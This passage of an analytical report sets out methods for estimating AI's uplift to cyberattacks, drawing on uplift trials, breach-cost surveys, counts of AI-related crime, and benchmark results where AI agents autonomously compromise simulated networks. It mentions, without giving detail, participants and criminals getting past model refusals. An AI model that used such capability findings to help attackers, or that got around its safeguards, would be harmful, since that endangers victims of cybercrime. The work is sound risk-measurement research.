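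The objection is convincing when the total matters most, as it does for a threshold in dollars. No one has tested which method is more accurate for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Until someone does, asking the same experts both kinds of question would make sense. A large gap between the answers would suggest that the model leaves out something the experts think is important.

### What each stage costs the attacker

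Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also divide attacks into stages, but they focus on the resources each stage requires. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team chose representative attacks using more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a simpler list of attack stages than ATT&CK. Experts then identified bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The method's final part is to measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for each bottleneck.

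Suppose an attack costs a gang $100,000, including $50,000 to develop an exploit and $5,000 to write deceptive emails. If AI cut both of these costs by 80%, the gang would save $40,000 on the exploit but only $4,000 on the emails. Of these two steps, only developing the exploit is a bottleneck under the 10% rule.

Which stages appear to matter can depend on whether a model uses probabilities or costs. In the ransomware model, obtaining tools has a 100% success rate, which AI can't raise, so any benefit has to show up in other factors. If those tools are expensive, a cost model would show the benefit directly. But a cost model might not count a cheap step as a bottleneck, even if that step usually fails and so stops most attacks. Murray and colleagues prefer using probabilities, partly because this may work better for other kinds of risk.

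An analyst also has to estimate how much more harm the lower costs would lead to. If the gang in the example kept spending the same amount, a 40% saving would let it carry out 67% more attacks. But if it were already making as many attacks as it could without attracting the police, it might keep the money instead. The analyst would therefore need to know how many attacks the gang would have made without AI and what limited that number.

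## Control groups in uplift experiments

A randomised trial can measure how often people succeed at a task without AI, which stage models mostly leave to expert judgement. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to an AI group or a control group, so the two groups should on average be equally skilled and determined. A large enough gap in their results is therefore good evidence that the AI caused it, and the control group's success rate is a small-scale no-AI baseline.

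Measured uplift depends on what resources the control group may use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Some researchers allow their controls only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others let them consult human experts. The same model will usually show less uplift when controls can ask an expert.

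### How much a small trial can show

Suppose 40 people attempt a break-in without AI and 4 succeed, while 10 of another 40 succeed with it. The success rates are 10% and 25%, so the uplift is 15 percentage points as a difference and 2.5 as a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

15 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ −1 to +31 points

The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.85 to 7.3, so the trial is compatible both with AI that slightly hinders attackers and with AI that makes them seven times as successful. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, which would double the number of successful attacks, would take about 2,300 people per group.

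If a task is so hard that none of the 40 controls succeeds, the uplift ratio can't be calculated, and the controls' true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

### Meta's study in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model helped people hack. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama. The simulations came from Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking.

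With Llama, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and saved about nine minutes per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole attack with or without help. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was marginal, but they acknowledge that results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects.

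The study had no separate control group. Everyone worked without Llama first, so people could apply in the second hour what they had learned in the first, which would exaggerate the uplift. Some also had less time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, which would understate it. Randomising the order would have dealt with both problems. More recent studies of defensive work are better designed in this respect. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot study of people repairing software flaws, has each participant fix two flaws by hand and two with a model. For every flaw, some participants work by hand and others use the model.

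### The RAND trial

The public record for 2025 and 2026 seems to contain only one sizeable randomised trial of AI help with hacking, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI.

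On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

The size of the trial helps explain why. If the participants had split evenly into novices and technical people, with and without AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 members. If completion rates were, say, 20% without AI and 38% with it, the 18-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +38 points. Novices' apparently larger gain from AI is even less certain, because that comparison combines the sampling errors of all four groups.

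The trial is therefore weak evidence that 2025 chatbots made little difference. It is better evidence that novices and moderately technical people rarely complete the harder attacks without AI.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. They suggest that AI gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The differences may understate AI's effect because they leave out people who failed. If slower people finish with AI but would have given up without it, their times raise the AI group's average.

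### Contests and tests without human controls

Other comparisons are larger but not randomised. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box, 120 teams using AI agents competed against 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose which category to enter, so those with agents may already have been more experienced or committed.

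*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice using an AI agent with 29 people who had entered an earlier competition. A study like this can show in detail how a beginner learns, but it can't separate the agent's contribution from the beginner's talent.

Most recent evaluations test the model without a person. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes results AISI published in December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. It reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of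 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results compare models with each other, so they include no estimate of what attackers could do without AI.

Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two human uplift trials in biology. The cyber results that Anthropic highlights in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 come from tests of the model's own skill, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Such tests are suited to assessing the risk of a model acting alone, which is part of OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, but they can't measure how much a model helps people.

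### What human reference times measure

Evaluators often report how long a task would take a person. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack. Cybench uses the time of the fastest human team in the original competition. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

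These times measure how difficult a problem is, not how likely people are to solve it, so they are not a human baseline. Suppose 200 teams attempt each of two problems, and the fastest solution to each takes two hours. If 150 teams solve the first problem and 4 solve the second, both have a reference time of two hours, but their success rates are 75% and 2%. An expert's time is also a poor predictor of a novice's performance, since the novice may never finish.

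Reference times are more useful for estimating the number of attempts, because a model that cuts a job from 20 hours of human work to two could let an attacker with limited time attack more targets.

### From a trial result to yearly damage

The earlier invented trial had a ratio of 2.5. If criminals already make 100,000 attempts a year at the crime it represents, 1% succeed, and each success costs $20,000, the damage without AI is $20 million a year. Multiplying by 2.5 gives $50 million with AI, an increase of $30 million.

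That calculation assumes that every attacker resembles the volunteers and uses AI, that the task represents the whole attack, and that real targets are as passive as the test machines. The table replaces these assumptions with others that are also invented.

| What the analyst needs to know | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who the attackers are | People like the volunteers cause 40% of the damage, and others gain nothing from AI | $8 million of the baseline affected |
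| How many of them use AI | Half | $4 million affected |
| Which stage the task represents | Only the break-in; AI users complete the remaining stages 80% as often as others | Ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0 |
| Whether targets are defended | Yes; AI-assisted attacks get past security staff 90% as often as others | Ratio falls to 1.8 |
| **Added damage per year** | **$4 million × (1.8 − 1)** | **$3.2 million** |

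This estimate is about a tenth of the first one, although the trial's results are the same in both. If there were already a million attempts a year instead of 100,000, the added damage would be $32 million. Sampling error in the trial also makes the estimate uncertain. Across the ratio's interval, 0.85 to 7.3, the result ranges from a $1.5 million reduction in damage to a $17 million increase, even if every other assumption is correct.

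A ratio measured on novices may be impossible for professionals. The novices' success rate rose from 10% to 25% in the trial, a ratio of 2.5. In the ransomware baseline published by Murray and colleagues, gangs already get into 60% of the companies they attack, and 2.5 times 60% is 150%. Adding the trial's 15 percentage points instead would give 75% and raise expected damage by 25%. The odds of success tripled in the trial, and tripling the gangs' odds would give 82% and raise expected damage by 36%. The trial can't show which of these is right, because no gang took part.

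Whether a trial finds uplift can depend on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which surveys trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes a study where novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer-based biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested novices in a physical laboratory and found that 5.2% of those with AI completed a set of procedures, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial had 153 participants, and the difference was well within the range expected by chance. The gap between test and practice may be smaller for hacking because it happens on computers, but a person who can exploit a flaw still has to avoid detection and collect the money.

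Defenders can reduce the difference between the two success rates without changing their ratio. If security staff stopped half of all intrusions, whether or not the attacker used AI, the trial's success rates would fall to 5% and 12.5%. The difference would halve, but the ratio would still be 2.5. The ratio changes only if AI makes attacks easier or harder to catch, and a trial on a test network without defenders can't measure this.

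Trials also provide little evidence about the number of attackers and attempts. The early help that RAND's novices received could lead more people to take up hacking, but a trial can't measure how many would start, because its volunteers have already agreed to take part.

### Controls who use AI anyway

A control group stops being a no-AI baseline if its members use AI. They may secretly use a chatbot, or read a search engine's answers without realizing that AI wrote them. Suppose 30% of the controls in the invented trial used AI and benefited as much as the AI group. The control group's success rate would be 14.5% instead of 10%, and the measured ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.7.

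Paskov and colleagues list several ways to keep a control group from using AI, such as blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops and monitoring what they do. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a study of programmers, let its control group use the internet but not AI, and recorded their screens to check that they complied. Researchers can also let participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI.

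Removing control participants who used AI from the results can introduce a new bias. If they turned to AI because they were stuck, the remaining controls will be unusually able and the AI will look less useful. It is safer to keep everyone in their original group and adjust for the difference in AI use. Here the measured difference is 10.5 points and AI use differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, so dividing 10.5 by 0.7 gives the true effect of 15 points, provided that AI helps the rule-breakers as much as everyone else.

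The AI group can have the opposite problem, because models may refuse to help. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Such refusals are realistic for a beginner using a commercial chatbot, but they would understate the help available to criminals who can get around the safeguards or run a model that has none.

### Volunteers and criminals

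Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals and other substitutes. Meta's volunteers had an hour per attack and RAND's had up to eight, while a criminal can spend months on a target and ask partners for help. More time could raise the success rate both with and without AI, and it isn't obvious which group would gain more. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first but much more after six months of learning to use AI.

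Criminals also have resources that a control group may lack. According to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied 97,895 discussion threads from crime forums and found that low-skilled offenders tend to rely on ready-made scripts because these work well. A trial in which the control group has to write its own code could therefore overstate AI's uplift, since criminals can already download working scripts. The control group would be a fairer comparison for a flaw that no available script exploits.

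### Models that are outdated by publication

RAND published its trial in May 2026, four months after the last participant finished. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, had solved every challenge from the trial. It used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, took less than an hour per challenge and cost under $20 in total. Its users gave it simple instructions that required almost no knowledge of hacking. It would therefore already have been wrong to conclude from the trial that publicly available AI gave novices little help with these tasks.

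Similarly, in biology, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial often gave participants incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate.

A model can also change during a trial. A researcher working on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants use the model before such an update and others use it after, the trial's result averages the effects of two different systems.

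The control group's results go out of date more slowly than those of the group that used AI. Researchers can test a new model on the same tasks and compare it with the old controls, as RAND in effect did. Reusing the controls is much cheaper than recruiting another 157 people, but it gives up the protection of randomisation, and it compares an agent that does nearly all the work with people who worked alone. It also requires tasks that the new model sometimes fails. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Human controls would then succeed even less often, so a trial would need many more participants or have to measure how far each person got.

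## Estimating the baseline after attackers have adopted AI

Recent records of real attacks include the effects of any AI the attackers used, because researchers can't keep criminals away from AI as they can a trial's control group. An analyst who wants a no-AI baseline has to use older data, or estimate how much of the recent damage was due to AI and subtract it.

### How much AI the published baselines contain

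For one of the two main published baselines, Lukosiute and colleagues aimed to measure cybercrime as it is today, including any part AI plays in it. But about $200 billion of their $500 billion estimate is based on a 2020 survey, which predates ChatGPT. The other $300 billion, for business losses and security spending, comes from much newer data. If AI had already raised that part by 10%, removing its effect would lower the total by about $27 billion. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but it is more than a quarter of a $100 billion threshold for added harm.

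Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world where any AI that attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task in their risk models. They argue that their data fit this definition because most of the statistics are up to two or three years old and so predate attackers' widespread use of AI. As evidence, they note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench in February 2025.

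Those scores don't meet the definition. Each benchmark has 40 tasks, so GPT-4o solved five and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved two. Both benchmarks test hacking, while many early criminal uses of AI involved deception. All five of the 2023 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, involve faked voices or faces. None of its 27 entries for 2024 describes AI carrying out part of the attack itself. The assumption therefore looks fairly safe for breaking into computers but weaker for phishing and invoice fraud.

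The newest data also makes a weaker no-AI baseline, because some of the attacks it covers involved AI. The ransomware baseline takes its ransom payments from a 2025 survey. In its annual study of data breaches, IBM (2026) reports that AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than the year before, which implies about 16% in the earlier year. If a fifth of the AI-involved breaches in that earlier year happened only because of AI, data from that year would overstate the no-AI number by about 3%. That error hardly matters, because a different choice for one of the model's inputs doubles the estimated damage.

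Updating the data would bring in more AI, along with changes that have nothing to do with it. For example, the ransomware baseline uses Sophos's figure of 29% for attacks that begin with a software flaw. According to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), that share fell 14 points to 18% in Sophos's latest survey. Using 18% would cut the model's damage by 38%, even if no gang had changed how it used AI. (The two percentages may cover companies of different sizes.)

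### Three ways to reconstruct a world without AI

The simplest method is to use records from a year such as 2022 as the baseline, adjusted for inflation and the number of people online. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so that year's records contain almost none of its effects. But the analyst then attributes every later change in crime to AI unless they adjust for it.

The year 2022 was also unusual. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and war changes what state hackers do. Bitcoin lost more than half its value over the year, and cryptocurrency prices affect both the dollar value of ransoms and how easily fraudsters can sell fake investments. The records for 2022 may be incomplete. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign that kept access to some networks for up to five years before anyone discovered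 it.

The second method assumes that damage would have kept growing at its earlier rate, g:

No-AI damage in year t = damage in 2022 × (1 + g)^(t − 2022)

Projecting the pre-AI growth rate, g, forward allows for long-running changes, such as the spread of online banking, but the result depends heavily on g. Suppose damage was 100 in 2022 and 175 in 2026. If it had been growing by 10% a year, the no-AI estimate for 2026 is 146, and AI has added 20%. If it had been growing by 20% a year, the no-AI estimate is 207, and AI seems to have reduced damage by 16%. The gap between the two estimates widens the further ahead the analyst projects.

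The choice between these methods can determine whether losses appear to be above or below the baseline, as the FBI's complaint totals show. Reported losses grew from $17.8 million in 2001 to $16.6 billion in 2024, an average of 35% a year, and then reached $20.9 billion in 2025. The 2025 total is 26% more than a baseline fixed at the 2024 level, but 6% less than the $22.3 billion predicted by the long-run trend. Neither percentage measures AI's full effect, because criminals already had AI in 2024.

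A trend can also fail to reflect a change in victims' behaviour. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by a security company, the share of victims who paid a ransom fell from 78% to 69% and then 59% over three editions. If the average payment stayed the same, gangs' income per victim fell by 24%, and attacks could have risen by 32% without increasing total ransoms.

The third method compares current attacks that used AI with those that didn't. Both groups face the same laws and cryptocurrency prices, so many outside changes largely cancel out. The comparison can still mislead because attackers choose whether to use AI, and those who do may be more skilled or prefer richer targets. The table shows how other changes since 2022 could distort each method's results.

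| What else changed | Frozen year | Projected trend | Comparison of present attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police takedowns | Fewer attacks hide uplift | Same problem, unless takedowns were already as effective | Little effect, unless police catch AI users more or less often |
| Ransom refusals | Lower payments hide uplift | Same problem, unless refusals were already rising as fast | Little effect if both groups of victims refuse equally often |
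| Cryptocurrency prices | A price rise can look like uplift | The trend may extend an old boom or crash | Little effect if the attacks happened at the same time |
| War | 2022 already includes the invasion of Ukraine | A trend from before 2022 leaves the invasion out | States at war may use AI more than criminals do |
| Reporting rules | Extra reports look like uplift | Extra reports look like uplift | Fuller reports may mention AI more often |
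| AI used by defenders | Better defences hide attackers' gains | Better defences hide attackers' gains | Victims with AI tools may be better at spotting AI |

### IBM's comparison of breaches

IBM's study is the most prominent example of the third method. The Ponemon Institute conducted it on 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. AI-driven attacks cost an average of $6.04 million per breach and other malicious attacks cost $5.03 million, according to Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026). The difference is $1.01 million, or 20%.

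IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) treats this gap as a cost that AI adds to each breach, but the gap could also partly reflect which industries were attacked. IBM found the highest concentrations of AI-driven attacks in financial services and energy, and breaches in finance cost $6.3 million on average, compared with an overall mean of $4.99 million.

Location could matter even more. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average cost of a US breach at $11.5 million. If one breach in nine was in the United States, the average elsewhere would be about $4.2 million. A US share 14 percentage points higher among AI-driven attacks than among other attacks could then explain the whole gap, even if AI had no effect on cost.

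Cost may also affect which attacks are labeled as involving AI. A company that loses $20 million will probably investigate more thoroughly than one that loses $200,000, so it has a better chance of finding out that AI was involved. IBM includes detection costs in the cost of a breach, so a long investigation also raises the total.

The gap could also be due to chance. At most about 150 of the 602 organisations can have suffered AI-driven breaches. If the standard deviation of costs was $5 million, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about $0.9 million either way. If costs varied more than that, the true gap could easily be zero.

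Matching victims by country, industry and size would deal with some of these problems, but it can also remove real uplift. If AI lets a gang break into a richer company than it could have otherwise, the extra cost is part of the uplift.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would raise the average cost of a malicious breach by only 5%, because a quarter of these breaches would cost 20% more. The average cost of all breaches has risen 12%, or about $530,000, since the previous study. If, in both years, AI added $1.01 million to each breach in which attackers used it, its spread from 16% to 25% of breaches would account for only about $90,000 of that rise.

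The study also can't show whether AI caused more breaches, because every organisation in it had suffered one. It provides little evidence about catastrophes either. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the breaches involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, so the sample leaves out the giant breaches that make up much of the tail.

IBM also found that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security. That is almost twice the cost difference associated with attackers' use of AI, but the evidence has similar weaknesses, since companies that buy the latest tools may be better run in other ways.

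### What counts of AI-related crime include

According to Nairametrics, the FBI recorded $893 million in losses from AI-related cybercrime in 2025, or 4.3% of all losses in its complaints. The figure may miss cases where victims didn't notice or mention AI. It may also overstate uplift, because many of the fraudsters would have stolen money without AI. The complaints don't show which error is larger.

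Estimates of AI's share of cybercrime vary widely with the definition used. Nairametrics also reports an INTERPOL finding that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa, based on survey data from 36 countries. African criminals probably don't use AI more than ten times as often as those who target Americans. INTERPOL's figure is a percentage of crimes, while the FBI's is a percentage of money, and "enabled" could cover anything from a translated email to an attack that AI ran.

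AI developers have better evidence of use because they can see what people ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the actions of users Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to the methods in ATT&CK. According to Anthropic's summary, republished by IT-Online, about 67% of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement.

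These percentages can help correct models that assume universal adoption. In the published ransomware baseline, gangs succeed at lateral movement 65% of the time. If only 6.5% of gangs used AI for this stage and it raised their success rate to 80%, the average across all gangs would be 66%. This is only an illustration, because the accounts belong to people caught misusing one company's models, and some attackers may have used another company's AI for lateral movement.

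The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have got better at detecting serious misuse. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to assess, which probably favours people who used the models heavily. They assessed accounts rather than individual attacks, and did not report how many attacks succeeded or estimate what the users would have achieved without Claude.

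*AI Hacking Incidents* draws on published reports from developers, security companies, governments and the press. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI reportedly did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The compilers grade the evidence for 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 entries were reported by two or more independent publishers. The compilers warn that their counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, so publishing habits could explain much of the growth. All five entries for February 2024, almost a fifth of that year's total, concern hacking groups that used ChatGPT, so a single disclosure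 by a developer can noticeably change the count. The list also includes attempts that did little or no harm, such as a phone call impersonating the chief executive of the password company LastPass.

Attacks where AI did some of the work rose from 16% of entries in 2025 to 45% in 2026. This rise is harder to explain by publicity alone, which would add entries without obviously changing the mix. But journalists and security companies may prefer to write about autonomous attacks, and the list has no comparable record of attacks without AI.

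### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported the results of the latest Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All of them worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026).

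The 84% is the sum of the 40% of cases in which attackers used AI and the 44% in which they exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems. This sum is the right total only if no case involved both. If the two were independent, the total would be 66%, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 44%.

An attack that exploits a company's AI system might have been possible without AI. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director who advises Semperis, told CBS News that intruders have long used whatever tools they find inside a network, and that the weakness that let them in was probably there before. The relevant figure for uplift from attackers' own use of AI is 40%.

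That figure is doubtful too. In France, attackers used AI in only 1% of attacks. If each country had the same number of respondents, the other eight would have to average 45%. Ransomware gangs operate across borders, so a difference that large more likely comes from how people understood or answered the question than from how gangs behave. Every French respondent also reported several successful attacks within a year, and 51% reported several in the same week, so it is unclear what they counted as a successful attack.

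The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. Semperis found that 69% of respondents had suffered more than one attack. If a company suffers five attacks and one involves AI, the company counts as a victim of an attack involving AI, even though AI was involved in only 20% of the attacks on it.

Securin (2026), a security company, analysed 7,061 confirmed ransomware victims and found that AI was critical to carrying out only a small number of campaigns. Gangs more often used it to draft messages, translate or fix scripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 65% of victims surveyed by Proofpoint, another security company, said AI had made the attack more effective. But victims saw only the attack that happened, so they had to guess how well the same gang would have done without AI.

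### From AI-assisted attacks to uplift

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks wouldn't measure uplift, because some of those attacks might have happened without AI. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year, 250 of them use AI, and 200 of those 250 would have happened anyway. Without AI there would have been 950 attacks, so AI added 50, an uplift of about 5%. Using only the 750 attacks that didn't involve AI as the baseline would put the uplift at 33%.

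| AI-assisted attacks that would have happened anyway | Attacks without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 200 | 950 | 5% |
| 125 | 875 | 14% |
| None | 750 | 33% |

An attack can count as one that would have happened without AI even if it would have hit a different victim. A gang that used AI to break into one company might have broken into another without it.

The uplift in damage can also differ from the uplift in the number of attacks. Suppose an ordinary attack causes $1 million in damage and an attack that uses AI causes 20% more. The year's damage is then $1.05 billion, compared with $950 million without AI. This is an uplift of 11%, about twice the uplift in the number of attacks, because AI also increased the damage from the 200 attacks that used it but would have happened anyway.

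Defenders' use of AI further complicates the baseline. If it stopped another 100 attacks during the year, there would have been 1,050 attacks without AI on either side. Attackers' AI would then have raised the number of attacks by about 5%, while AI as a whole would have lowered it by about 5%. Analysts therefore need to state whether their baseline excludes only attackers' AI or defenders' AI as well.

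It is hard to estimate the 200 attacks that would have happened without AI. Evidence can come from what the same gangs did before they had AI, or from what they do after losing it. Suppose a developer banned a group of gangs and their attacks fell by a fifth relative to those of similar gangs that kept their accounts. That would suggest that about a fifth of the banned gangs' attacks had depended on the model. If the banned gangs quickly switched to another model, the comparison would understate how useful AI was to them.

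### When a 20% rise would be visible

Estimates of total damage are too uncertain to reveal a rise of 20%, but much of that uncertainty is about the level of damage and not about how it changes. A single source measured the same way every year can be badly wrong about the level and still show the change correctly:

Recorded growth = true growth × (share recorded this year ÷ share recorded last year)

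Growth here means this year's figure divided by last year's. Suppose a police database captures an unknown share of losses, somewhere between 3% and 30%. Any estimate of total losses from it is uncertain by a factor of ten. But if that share stays the same every year, a 20% rise in true losses raises recorded losses by 20%.

The rise also has to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose an analyst has five years of data from before AI and three from after, with no underlying trend. If chance typically moves the yearly figure by 10%, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 14 percentage points, so a rise of 20% would be detectable. If chance moves it by 20%, which is realistic for heavy-tailed losses, the margin is about 29 points and the same rise could easily be noise. Attack counts are therefore more promising than dollar losses, although they would miss uplift that increases the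 loss per attack.

The assumption that a constant share of attacks is reported is a strong one, because reporting rates can change from year to year. Even a real rise in attacks could have causes other than AI. The security company NCC Group counted 1,049 attacks claimed by ransomware gangs in October 2026, up from about 850 in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). NCC Group linked the increase to AI that finds software flaws quickly.

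But a gang called N0n, which NCC Group first observed in September, claimed 133 of October's attacks. Without those, the monthly rise would have been about 7%, or somewhat more if September's total also included attacks by N0n. Gangs can exaggerate their claims, and NCC Group warns that experienced criminals may be operating under new names. Besides AI, new gangs get help from services that let criminals run attacks under their own brand with someone else's ransomware and infrastructure, according to ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*.

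Comparing crimes in the same database can remove some of these influences. Suppose reports of a crime that AI makes much easier rise by 30%, while reports of a crime where AI is little help rise by 10%. If both would otherwise have grown equally, AI raised the first by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). The effect of new reporting rules would cancel out if they affected both crimes equally. The method fails if criminals abandon the second crime for the first, because the switch raises one count and lowers the other.

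### Narrower indicators

Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel that would judge AI's effect on one type of crime at a time. Analysts would prepare the panel's evidence by choosing a representative set of attacks, weighting each by its share of total damage and tracking signs of AI use in each.

One possible sign of AI's effect is a shorter time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack, because AI could help attackers write exploits faster. The dates are often public, and the measure doesn't depend on victims' estimates of their losses. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research released around a security conference that August. It describes faster exploitation as one of several signs that defenders have less time to respond.

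Analysts can easily mistake incomplete data for faster exploitation, though. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 200 days. The true average is 105 days, but the average for flaws disclosed a month ago is 10 days because only the fast cases have happened so far. Analysts can avoid this error by measuring the share of flaws exploited within 30 days of disclosure, counting only flaws that have been public for at least that long.

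AI also changes which flaws become public. THE Journal reports that one AI system found 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, 99.4% of them new. If attackers ignore most of these, the share of public flaws exploited within 30 days will fall, even if they are working faster on the flaws they care about.

Faster attacks increase risk only when attackers can exploit a flaw before it is fixed. If a company takes 60 days to fix a flaw and attackers need 30 days to exploit it, the company is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the company is exposed for 55 days, which is 83% longer. A company that fixes the flaw in three days is not exposed in either case.

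Traces of AI in malware are more direct evidence of adoption. Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Investigators also look for comments or a coding style typical of AI, but these are less reliable, partly because attackers can delete the comments. False alarms are another problem. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written malware and 5% of malware written by people. If AI wrote 10% of the samples, the detector flags 13.5% of them, and a third of those are false alarms. If human programmers then pick up habits from AI and the false alarm rate rises to 10%, the detector will flag 18% of samples, a third more than before, even though AI still wrote only 10%.

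Criminal forums may show adoption earlier, because people ask for advice before they attack and sellers advertise new tools. But posts about AI don't prove that anyone has used it in an attack, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what their AI can do. The most capable groups don't discuss their methods in public, and a police raid on a forum can drive its users to places researchers can't monitor. What users say about results is probably more informative than how often they mention AI. If several people complain that a tool doesn't work, their posts are evidence against uplift, but a researcher who only counts mentions of AI would take them as evidence for it.

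Changes in the workforce of scam compounds are another possible sign, but they are hard to interpret. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that gangs might need fewer forced workers if AI could run scams more cheaply. If AI instead made each worker more productive, gangs might want more of them. Because the number of workers could rise or fall as damage rises, an analyst would also need to know how much each worker steals.

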